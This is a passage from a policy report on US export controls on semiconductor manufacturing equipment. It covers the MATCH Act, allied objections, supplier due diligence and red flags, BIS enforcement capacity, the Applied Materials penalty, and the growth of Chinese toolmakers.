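so only a third of the power reaches the plasma. The network adjusts itself continuously to make the plasma look like 50 ohms. Makers of solar cells and coated glass need the same device for the same reason.

The agencies could leave any of the six categories uncontrolled, but they would have to explain their method and certify that the US government had no information indicating that the category qualified. An official would find that hard to certify for a category as broad as lasers, so the text biases the assessment towards control.

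The word "certain" comes before the radio-frequency generators in the list, and may also apply to the matching networks, optics and lasers that follow. It doesn't apply to the chucks or the light sources. That makes sense for chucks, which have few uses outside making chips and similar devices, but less sense for deep-ultraviolet lasers, because eye surgeons use lasers of the same 193-nanometre wavelength to reshape the cornea.

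The bill defines a chokepoint item as a tool or "a component therefor", without the phrase "specially designed", so whether an eye clinic's supplier would need a licence depends on how BIS interpreted "therefor". If BIS read it to mean specially designed for a chipmaking tool, the surgical laser would not need a licence, but neither would the generator that glass coaters also use. If BIS listed components by performance, both would need one. If it asked whether a particular laser was going into a scanner, the rule would again be an end-use control.

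The chokepoint test has the same problem with components. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese product removes an item from control only if two conditions hold. China and other restricted countries must produce enough to meet 75 percent of their current demand, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to be indifferent between the product and the market leader's "tool". If Chinese toolmakers needed 2,000 generators a year, domestic output of comparable quality would have to reach 1,500. But toolmakers, not chipmakers, choose generators, and the Senate bill provides no test for toolmakers' preferences.

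The Senate bill and the original House bill also measure Chinese capability as of the date the bill becomes law, so Chinese progress after that date would apparently not lead to an item's release. The later House texts have no fixed date and require a new review every year for five years, which better suits controls that lose value as other suppliers appear. The June text also directs the agencies to consult allies during the review.

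### "Directly or indirectly"

The bill could restrict components in a second way, which may matter more than the list of chokepoints. All four texts restrict the sites of Chinese toolmakers and of advanced chip factories. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would have to prohibit exports of every "applicable item" from that country to those sites. An applicable item need not have anything to do with making chips, so an office printer sent to Naura could be one.

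The definition covers any item that "is or can be made" subject to the EAR. Three kinds of foreign-made goods are included by name:

- direct products of technology or software subject to the EAR, or of plants and major equipment that are themselves such products
- goods with any controlled American content at all
- goods containing chips that someone has presumably designed or produced, "directly or indirectly", with technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR

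The existing direct product rules cover only equipment and components in particular list entries, and only when they are made using technology or software in certain other entries. The bill's definition has neither limit. A purely mechanical valve contains no chip, but if the German workshop that machines it used American software to program its machine tools, the valve might still be a direct product of that software.

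The word "indirectly" removes another limit. Under the present rules, a deposition machine of wholly Japanese design does not bring its output under the controls, even if the machine contains a chip that is itself covered. Under the bill it probably would, because US technology would have contributed to the output, one or more steps removed. The practical effect would be limited, because BIS already tells sellers to presume that any chip involved American tools. The wording would mainly remove the defence available to a seller that traced how its chips were made and found no American tools.

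The agencies could also control a foreign tool through its American parts. The bill lets them restrict what buyers do with "essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction. For example, BIS could let ASML's light-source subsidiary in San Diego ship light sources to the Netherlands only if the finished scanners do not go to China. This would restrict a tool by controlling a component, the reverse of the toolmaking rule.

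### Servicing

Each text defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and passing on good maintenance practice. The April bills required a licence for servicing at restricted Chinese sites and directed officials to refuse it. The later House texts still require the licence but no longer direct officials to refuse it. They also mention General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars dealing in goods that one knows were exported illegally. McGuire had suggested using it in the same way, reasoning that the advanced factories BIS had marked had probably obtained some equipment in violation of the rules.

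McGuire thought that China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet scanners running without ASML, and that a ban on servicing would gradually reduce its existing production of 7-nanometre chips. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who disagrees. The specialist thinks a ban would probably hand the machines to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company hoping to enter lithography, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and study their data. Both could be right if output fell at first while Chinese engineers learned from the repairs.

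### Objections from the Netherlands, the EU, ASML and China

The Dutch government objects above all to the principle of the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said it was fundamentally wrong for Washington to want the power to intervene in foreign companies, and called the bill extraordinarily unwise and unnecessary given existing rules, according to the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant (*Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*). Both the Dutch parliament and the cabinet have written to Congress. In mid-November 2026 the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, in a statement reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

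Other European officials share the objection and regard the bill as a breach of sovereignty that would also speed up the development of Chinese competitors, according to 聯合新聞網's *美限制ASML銷陸 荷總理批：不明智*, a Taiwanese news report. The Netherlands is seeking a common EU position, and its government has indicated that it would try to block the law's implementation. Jetten refused to say whether he would use ASML's importance to American chipmakers as leverage, but he ruled nothing out. The bill would also affect ASML's suppliers, and VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ* names Zeiss and TRUMPF among the companies at risk.

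ASML is concerned about its sales in China, which it expects to make up about 20 percent of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent (about €9.5 billion) in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Some of this trade could continue under the bill, because its minimum list leaves out the dry scanners used for older chips, though the agencies could add them. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. According to the Hindustan Times article, toolmakers' sales in China help pay for the research that keeps them ahead, and a shortage of scanners would limit supplies of the ordinary 28-nanometre chips in cars and consumer electronics, about two-thirds of which China makes.

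China's government denounced the measures as a danger to global supply chains in July, when lawmakers moved to put them into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Some American opponents fear that foreign companies will stop buying American parts. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under arms export rules in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites free of American components. The comparison fits the bill's power over essential components well, since that power gives ASML a reason to replace them, but it fits the rule on chips less well. A European satellite maker could find another supplier for an American part, but a toolmaker would have to find chips made without any American equipment, which McGuire considers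 effectively impossible.

The sponsors reply that the bill restricts only what China cannot make for itself. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) presents it as a way to harmonise allied controls and close loopholes in servicing and in lists of companies. Supporters point out that American companies have so far borne the cost of lost sales. McGuire cited the Select Committee's finding that, between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies that American firms could not freely supply, while their total sales to China grew by half. Some of that rise may reflect a longer list of restricted companies, but foreign toolmakers clearly kept customers that American ones lost.

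The House Select Committee on the CCP also responded to the argument about substitution. It said a ban would not change China's goals, because China already gives its toolmakers very high priority and they may be receiving as much capital as they can use. This response addresses state funding but not customers. A ban would give Chinese chip factories a reason to help local companies debug inferior scanners, which they have little reason to do while they can buy Dutch ones.

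The bill addresses concerns about sovereignty by letting an ally avoid US controls if it adopts equivalent ones, and by letting the United States lift its controls when the ally does so. Jetten objects to this arrangement because the Dutch government would be choosing its policy under an American deadline.

### The state of the bill in early December 2026

The MATCH Act is not yet law. Its supporters have attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the US defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that the bill had changed little. In the one change Eastland describes, ASML and other companies would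 need permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban, as in the later House texts.

As of 5 December, the negotiators had not published the combined text, so the deadline for allies was uncertain. Press reports that week put it at either 150 days, as in the Senate version, or eight months, as in the House version. If the president signed the bill on 20 December, allies would have until mid-May 2027 under the Senate version or mid-August under the House version, not counting any extension. Both chambers still have to vote on the package. Jetten plans to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

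## Tracing parts: what suppliers must find out and what agencies can check

A maker of ordinary parts usually sees only the first sale. Suppose a valve maker in Ohio sells to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor supplies an assembler in Malaysia, which builds gas cabinets for a Shanghai company that makes etching tools. The assembler knows what the valves are for but may treat its customer's name as a trade secret. Unless a countrywide control covers such valves, whether US law restricts the sale depends on how much of this chain the valve maker knows about or thinks highly likely.

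### Answers to suppliers who could not trace their goods

Companies raised this problem in their comments on the October 2022 rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security replied a year later. Most of the replies concern sales to chip factories. Section 744.23 treats an exporter who lacks knowledge about a chip factory differently from one who lacks knowledge about toolmaking.

| Problem raised | BIS's answer | Paragraph concerned |
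|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't tell which factories make advanced chips, so they will drop lawful sales or lose them while waiting for a licence | Guidance should reduce this | Chip factories |
| A distributor knows that some of its goods go into chipmaking but can't account for all of them | Licence for everything, except items it can show are not for chipmaking in China | Chip factories |
| Many layers of purchasing separate a component maker from the factory | A real difficulty, but the control stays | Chip factories |
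| Is a customer's certificate enough? | Good practice, but not decisive | Toolmaking |

BIS said exporters had also turned away business after it widened an earlier rule on military customers, and that they did so considerably less once it published guidance. It gave no figures. When a firm drops a sale because it can't identify the factory, the sale doesn't appear in licensing data, so BIS would have trouble measuring the problem.

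The answer to the distributor is the strictest. Suppose a distributor ships 1,000 clean-room filters a year to China, of a type listed in 3B991. It knows that some go to chip factories but not which chips those factories make. If it can show that 300 will go to pharmaceutical plants, it needs a licence only for the other 700. The toolmaking rule does not require a licence by default when the end use is unknown.

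The Bureau of Industry and Security told the commenter worried about layers of purchasing that the control will affect Chinese companies less if they are open about their capabilities. This makes sense for a factory producing older chips, because disclosure can remove the licence requirement, but not for a toolmaker. The toolmaking rule covers both old and new kinds of tool, so a Chinese company that tells its supplier it builds etching machines gives the supplier the knowledge that triggers the requirement, and therefore has a strong reason to disclose as little as possible.

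A commenter asked about certificates but cited the wrong section of the regulations, and BIS read the question as one about toolmaking. Exporters have to weigh a certificate against everything else they learn in the normal course of business. If a buyer certifies that the pumps it is buying are for solar-cell production, but the seller's engineer has walked through the hall where the buyer assembles deposition tools, the seller cannot rely on the certificate.

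### When a seller has to ask

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, whose core dates from 1996, explains how far a seller has to investigate. Unless a specific rule requires otherwise, a seller may rely on what the customer says and has no duty to check it until a red flag appears. The seller then has to inquire and decide whether the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

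In the guidance's example of self-blinding, a company tells its sales staff to ask customers not to discuss what the product is for. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. It can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a parts maker needs some way for a field engineer's observations to reach the people who approve shipments.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added eight red flags to the list. Numbers 20 to 25 concern customers and their orders:

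- **20:** A factory that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones.
- **21:** The final user is unclear, for example because a distributor with no factory orders equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs.
- **22:** Someone asks for goods or services involving an item that should have needed a licence, and it is doubtful that anyone obtained one.
- **23:** Someone asks for service on a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use.
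- **24:** A new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a company on the Entity List, particularly if the supplier used to sell that company much the same thing.
- **25:** A new customer wants an item that the supplier designed or modified for a company now on the Entity List.

Red Flags 24 and 25 address the pattern that the House Select Committee suspected in Lam Research's sales, where new companies seemed to take over from restricted ones. Red Flag 25 is also the most useful for parts. If a pump maker once modified its pump controller to suit a Naura deposition tool, and an unfamiliar Beijing company orders the same version a year after Naura's listing, the pump maker has to find out why. An order for a standard valve wouldn't raise the same suspicion, because thousands of customers want the identical model. Red Flag 24 assumes that the supplier knows who leads its customer's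 engineering team, which is probably true of a company that sells a few scanners a year but probably not of one with 4,000 valve customers.

None of the 29 red flags describes a customer that builds chipmaking tools, but number 13, an older one, contains a useful test. It covers parts for military and space equipment, and applies when a customer orders enough parts to service a hundred machines in a country known to have only two. The same comparison could distinguish repair orders from production orders in chipmaking. Suppose an etching tool contains 40 valves and a factory replaces four per tool each year. A factory with ten such tools would need 40 valves a year, while an order for 2,000 would be enough to build 50 new tools. BIS has not extended number 13 to chipmaking parts, but it describes its lists as illustrative, so a seller who notices such a mismatch shouldn't ignore it.

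### What a supplier can put on file

A supplier can keep four kinds of record to show it acted properly, but each has a weakness when the product is a common part.

The first record a supplier needs is the part's classification, with the reasons for it. The maker of a radio-frequency generator, for example, would file evidence that the same model goes into machines that coat glass, because that use takes the generator out of 3B001. It should review the classification whenever BIS creates entries such as 3B993 and 3B994, because a new entry can change the status of a shared component.

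A bill of materials lists everything in a machine, including which valves it uses, but it belongs to the company that assembles the tool. That company can refuse a parts maker's request to see the relevant line. The document is more useful to a foreign toolmaker, which needs it to calculate how much controlled American content its machine contains.

Serial numbers mostly help after a sale. If a pump sold to a solar-cell plant in Hefei comes back for repair from a toolmaker in Shanghai, the pump's maker learns that the toolmaker has it and that the plant may have passed it on. The original sale was lawful if the maker had no reason for doubt, but the maker now has reason to question the next order from Hefei. Cheap valves may carry only a batch number, which no longer identifies the buyer once a distributor splits the batch among customers.

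End-user statements are the most familiar record. A good one identifies the site where the part will be used and its purpose there, and commits the buyer not to resell it without permission, but a buyer that intends to deceive the supplier will sign it anyway.

### Why customs data seldom identify a toolmaking part

BIS has called corporate compliance "the keystone of effective controls". Officials need companies' help partly because their own trade data contain little information about parts.

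Customs services classify traded goods under the Harmonized System, an international set of numbered headings. Chipmaking machines have their own heading, 8486, so trade statistics show fairly well which countries sell them to China. But most parts that have their own heading are classified under it whatever machine they go into. A valve falls under 8481 and a vacuum pump under 8414, whether the importer is a dairy, an oil refinery or a maker of etching tools, so customs officers can't tell from the heading which of these parts are for chipmaking tools.

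A US export filing also names the exporter and the recipient, and gives the value, destination and export control classification. The filing is step 27 in BIS's numbered steps for exporters, and by then the exporter should already have decided whether it needs a licence, so the form mostly records the exporter's own conclusion. The filing for the Ohio valves names a distributor in Singapore, but it doesn't show whether the distributor will send them on to a toolmaker. No US filing covers the gas cabinet's later shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai, or a foreign-made pump that falls under US law through a direct product rule but never enters the United States.

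Analysts can still combine records to spot a new company that starts buying the same mix of pumps, valves and generators that Naura bought before its listing, provided that an American company sold both sets of goods. This would give officials a lead to investigate.

### End-use checks in China

BIS inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks, which include pre-licence checks to test whether a buyer is genuine before shipment and post-shipment verifications to look for the goods afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how post-shipment verifications work. Specialists in the United States use shipping, licensing and intelligence records to pick risky shipments. An export control officer visits the buyer and asks to see the goods. The specialist then recommends a rating: favourable,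 unfavourable, or "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the buyer didn't cooperate. An unfavourable or unverified rating should lead to a watch-list entry, and an unfavourable one should also open an investigation.

BIS needs the Chinese government's permission to conduct end-use checks in China. In January 2024 a BIS official said that Beijing had allowed none for more than two years before October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that lets it move a company to the Entity List if officials can't complete a check within 60 days. BIS then completed more than 130 checks in China within a year, so the threat worked, at least for companies that had something to lose by being listed.

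The auditors compared the number of verifications with all US exports to China and Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

BIS checked about a hundredth of 1 percent of exports in 2024, so the audit's summary is accurate but misleading in putting the share at less than 1 percent. Most exports are harmless, so the share of risky shipments that BIS checked must be higher, but the audit doesn't give it. The early figures are hard to reconcile with Beijing's refusals, but they include Hong Kong and count checks that BIS approved whether or not anyone carried them out. Many of the checks counted for 2021 and 2022 therefore probably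 took place in Hong Kong or not at all.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 remained open in BIS's case system long after they should have been closed. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million in total. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but no specialist had rated the results and passed them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for that step after a favourable result and five after an unfavourable one, yet 38 cases had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unfavourable results, nobody had put the Chinese parties on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system doesn't send reminders and staff have to look up each case by hand. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but disputed the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that checks are only one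 part of its enforcement work.

Parts would be hard to trace even with better records. When a commenter doubted in 2022 that the US government could follow equipment resold inside China, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that toolmakers usually have staff on site and that some licences require a Chinese import certificate. Neither helps much with parts, because valve makers don't keep engineers at their customers' factories and a valve shipped without a licence isn't covered by the certificate requirement. An officer can read the serial number on a scanner, but 500 valves sold to a toolmaker may be inside a dozen machines in several cities by the time an officer arrives. If a distributor has lied about its customers, officers will begin their check at its warehouse, after the valves have left.

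### Staff and money

In fiscal 2025, BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of them. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. If the number was the same in 2025, each made an average of about 65 checks, on goods of every kind, from firearms to machine tools.

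Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, described its enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The unit has $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026. For 2027, the administration asked for $301 million and 669 positions, along with 40 more officials overseas and 38 positions for engineers and other experts who would, among other things, make the technical judgements on which cases depend. The request would a little more than double the unit, well short of the increase Kessler described. The experts matter for parts because an agent can't bring a case about a pump until someone has decided whether it is "specially designed".

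BIS as a whole received $235 million for 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but that bill was still a committee draft in mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that much of the recent money went to controls on Russia.

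Licensing seems less likely to be the bottleneck. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, and it expected the December 2024 rules to add only 75 applications a year. But 62 days is a long wait for a supplier whose main advantage is quick delivery.

Kessler cited the rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 as proof of stronger enforcement. These totals depend heavily on a few large cases. BIS's administrative penalties for 2025 came to $108 million, including $95 million from a single case against the chip-design software company Cadence. The Applied Materials penalty alone is more than twice the 2025 administrative total. Such cases can make other large companies more cautious, but they provide little evidence of how often BIS catches a distributor reselling pumps.

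### Subsidiaries of listed companies

A supplier that checks only its customer's name against the Entity List may miss that the customer is an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), BIS left the rule's text unchanged when it extended the year-old suspension in November 2026, so the restrictions will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

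The 50% rule is based on ownership, not control. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that coverage passes down through a chain of companies. Suppose Naura owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of a valve maker in Suzhou. The holding company is covered, so the valve maker is too, even though Naura's economic share of the valve maker is only 30 percent. If Naura instead owned 49 percent of the valve maker directly and appointed its whole board, the rule would not cover it.

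The larger change for suppliers would be a duty to investigate their customers' ownership. The older guidance generally lets a seller take the customer's word until something looks wrong. Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knows its customer has a listed owner must work out the exact percentage that owner holds, and may need a licence if it can't. Ownership of private Chinese companies can be hard to establish from abroad, and a valve maker would have to do the same research for a $2,000 order as a scanner maker for a $60 million one.

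Lawyers disagree about whether that duty already applies. Crowell & Moring advises that it continues despite the suspension. But according to BIS's own text, the first suspension put Red Flag 29 on hold, and the November extension amends the same part of the regulations, so the firm's advice is probably more cautious than the law requires.

While the suspension lasts, a supplier can generally sell EAR99 generators to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed toolmaker, as long as the parent or another listed company has no role in the sale. Goods on the Commerce Control List still need a licence if they are for toolmaking in China, regardless of who owns the buyer.

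### Letters to individual companies

BIS can tell a company directly that a sale needs a licence, by sending what is called an "is-informed" letter. A company that receives one can't claim it didn't know a licence was required, and officials don't have to prove what it had worked out for itself. The letter takes effect without a published rule or public comment, and BIS can use it to name a factory that the regulations describe only in general terms. BIS sent such letters in April 2026 about Hua Hong, another Chinese chip manufacturer.

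A letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors without one, including foreign ones, can keep selling until BIS writes to them or publishes a rule. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied Materials a letter about SMIC, and four months later a manager there warned colleagues that rival suppliers were "knocking on their door". The company's response to the letter led to the largest penalty BIS has imposed over chipmaking tools.

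### The Applied Materials case

The facts come from BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which quotes heavily from the company's internal documents. Applied Materials makes ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts. They are older types, classified under 3B991, and before September 2020 the company shipped them to SMIC without a licence. A letter that month required licences for sales of these machines to SMIC because of the risk of military use. In December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, which extended the licence requirement to all items subject to the EAR.

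Managers had begun planning for such restrictions in spring 2020. Their plan, which they called "dual-build", moved the last stages of production to South Korea:

1. SMIC ordered an implanter.
2. The Gloucester plant partly built the modules that form the working core of the machine.
3. It shipped these to a Korean subsidiary with nearly all the remaining parts, including power supplies, controllers and software.
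4. The subsidiary and a local contractor finished assembling the modules and tested them.
5. The modules went to SMIC in China, where they were joined to an outer enclosure and a wafer-loading unit that came from Singapore.

The company made its last unlicensed direct shipment from Gloucester on 21 September 2020. The day after the letter arrived, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. At the same time, the company applied for licences to ship directly, but it went ahead in Korea because it feared that SMIC would not wait for BIS to decide. It estimated that implanter sales of $112–150 million a year were at stake.

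Between March 2021 and June 2022 the company sent 54 sets of this equipment from Korea to SMIC. It attempted two more shipments, one in November 2020 and one in July 2022. BIS counted 56 violations, involving goods worth about $126 million.

The company's trade compliance group had argued that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment, which would make it Korean. Staff drew up a checklist for this test, based largely on hours of labour. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when an order passed the checklist.

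The need for a licence depended heavily on whether the implanters were foreign-made. Entry 3B991 doesn't itself require a licence for China, so an implanter made in Korea could have contained many American modules and still had no controlled American content under the de minimis rule. That rule didn't apply to American-made implanters, and every shipment of those to SMIC needed a licence.

BIS rejected the argument. Substantial transformation is a customs-law test used to help decide a product's country of origin, and it does not appear in the EAR. Labour hours don't matter either. BIS treated the implanters as American because their production had begun in Massachusetts for a particular SMIC order and almost every part needed to finish them had also come from there. Further assembly and testing abroad, with "little or no" foreign content, did not make them foreign products to which the de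 minimis rule could apply. The enclosure and wafer-loading unit from Singapore were never subject to the EAR.

This reasoning is persuasive here, because the company used the Korean stage only for SMIC and still shipped implanters for all its other customers from Gloucester. The company's lawyers told BIS that a high-voltage power supply and a cable may have gone straight to Korea from elsewhere. BIS evidently thought this too little to matter, but the order doesn't specify how much equipment would have to bypass Gloucester to change the result. No court examined the theory, because the company settled and admitted the conduct.

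The settlement became public on 11 February 2026, although BIS (2026) dated its announcement the following day. The penalty was $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum. That is about two years of the implanter sales the company had feared losing, and about 1 percent of its revenue for 2022. The company must also carry out two audits of its sales of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed a three-year ban on the company's exports but suspended it, and can activate it if the company fails to pay or to finish the audits. According to BIS, the compliance staff and senior managers responsible no longer work at the company. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations.

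The settlement came more than five years after the first attempted shipment, and five years is the usual limit for bringing an export case. Later in February, the head of BIS's enforcement unit asked Congress to extend the limit to ten years, according to Mondaq.

An end-use check in China would not have exposed this scheme, because SMIC was the declared customer and the implanters were where the company had sent them. BIS needed the history of the parts before they reached China, and could reconstruct it because a large American company had kept its orders, shipping records and emails. A chain of small distributors in several countries would leave far fewer records, most of them outside the reach of an American subpoena.

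Fenwick, a law firm, notes that BIS has since extended its jurisdiction to some foreign-made tools for SMIC through the direct product rules. Moving all the work abroad would therefore protect a seller of advanced tools less than it would have in 2021.

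## What the controls have done to Chinese toolmaking and to foreign suppliers

Chinese chip factories bought 8 percent of their equipment from Chinese makers in 2021 and 23.2 percent in 2025, according to Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. In the same years, Washington restricted the parts that Chinese toolmakers could buy and put most of the large toolmakers on the Entity List. Chinese toolmaking has clearly grown under the controls, but analysts disagree about whether it would have grown faster or slower without them. They have far more data on finished tools than on parts.

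### The share of tools that China buys at home

Other sources put the 2025 share at 35 percent, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, takes this figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The consultancy Deloitte China also arrived at 35 percent, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026).

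The Chinese research firm Ijiwei publishes both numbers and explains the gap. In its data, Chinese makers received about 23 percent of the money that factories spent on new equipment in 2025 but accounted for 35 percent of the equipment installed, as 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean news report, sets out. If the two numbers describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one:

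(0.23 ÷ 0.35) ÷ (0.77 ÷ 0.65) ≈ 0.55

Some of that difference comes from the mix of machines, since foreign companies supply nearly all the scanners, which are the most expensive.

The 35 percent figure probably covers recent installations rather than every machine in Chinese factories. Suppose Chinese companies made 60 percent of the machines added in 2025. For their share of all installed machines to rise from 25 to 35 percent, the machines added that year would have to make up 29 percent of the total at year-end, which would be a very fast expansion.

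The share varies widely around this average by type of tool. The table compares Ijiwei's estimates of Chinese companies' share inside China, from Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*, with their share of the world market in 2025, from CSET's *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Type of tool | Share inside China | Share of world market, 2025 |
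|---|---|---|
| Resist stripping | Over 80% | Counted under etching |
| Etching | 50–60%, for older chips | 10.2%, with cleaning |
| Film deposition | 20–30% | 9.8% |
| Wafer polishing | No estimate | 12.6% |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 0.2% |

These estimates are rough. The industry association puts the domestic share of deposition equipment in China above 40 percent, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026), well above Ijiwei's range. The world shares rest on firmer data, because toolmakers report their revenue to the research firm TechInsights, which fills the gaps with public information and modelling. But CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and does not measure what a company can build. The data also exclude tools that a conglomerate makes only for itself, such as any that Huawei builds for its own production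 lines.

A government purchasing quota raises Chinese toolmakers' market share with or without foreign export controls. Van Gerven cites reports that Beijing now requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers before it will approve an expansion. Tom's Hardware calls the same figure an informal target, which the memory maker YMTC has reportedly passed at its third factory in Wuhan. The investment research firm Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to take 28 percent of the country's market for wafer-processing equipment in 2026 and 52 percent in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

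### Revenue and margins at Naura, AMEC and others

Naura, the Chinese toolmaker with the widest range, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in all of 2020 and 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis of company filings cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Revenue at AMEC, which is strongest in etching, grew by 36.6 percent in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan. Piotech, a deposition specialist, nearly doubled its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, the first year after BIS put it and Naura on the Entity List.

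Chinese toolmakers' revenue kept growing in 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the first-half accounts of ten listed companies and found that nine had raised revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent. Naura reported 25 percent revenue growth (Li, 2026, *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*).

Audited revenue is good evidence that customers are buying, but sales were rising sharply across the industry. SEMI (2026), the equipment industry's trade association, reported that world sales of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45 percent higher than a year earlier. ACM Research, a US-listed company that does most of its business through a Shanghai subsidiary on the Entity List, grew by 37 percent in the same quarter, according to Benzinga's *ACM Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*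 (2026). That is impressive for a company under such restrictions, but slower than the market.

ACM Research's revenue rose by only 15 percent in 2025, the first year after the listing, and the company forecasts growth of 38 to 42 percent for 2026. The listing may have hurt the company for a year while it replaced American parts, or its customers may have bought more machines in 2026, as customers did everywhere.

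But gross margins fell in 2025, by 1.9 points to 39.2 percent at AMEC and by 5.7 points to 44.4 percent at ACM Research. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese suppliers were undercutting one another at factories that foreign companies used to supply. Costlier substitutes for restricted parts would also reduce margins, but the companies' accounts do not separate the two causes. Hsiao adds that the two largest increases in first-half profit came mostly from items unrelated to selling equipment.

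Companies' descriptions of their own products deserve more caution than their financial accounts. In China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026), AMEC's chairman says that the company has developed 54 types of high-end equipment and that customers run more than 8,800 of its process chambers on over 220 production lines. The 60 percent in the headline is a target for the range of machines AMEC can offer, not for how many it will sell.

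### Foreign parts in Chinese lithography machines

Market statistics count the full price of a tool as sales by the company that sells it. Suppose a Chinese etching machine costs $3 million and contains $900,000 of Japanese pumps, valves and power supplies. The statistics count all $3 million as Chinese equipment. If every Chinese tool had the same proportion of foreign parts, subtracting those parts would reduce Chinese makers' 2025 share of their home market from 23 percent to about 16 percent. The real proportion surely varies a good deal between machines, and toolmakers have little reason to publish it.

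More is known about lithography, because reporters have followed it closely. A source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that hopes to enter lithography, has begun to manufacture immersion scanners, but that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). The tech news outlet The Information had reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The 2027 target is about 15 percent of the 131 immersion systems that ASML shipped in 2025.

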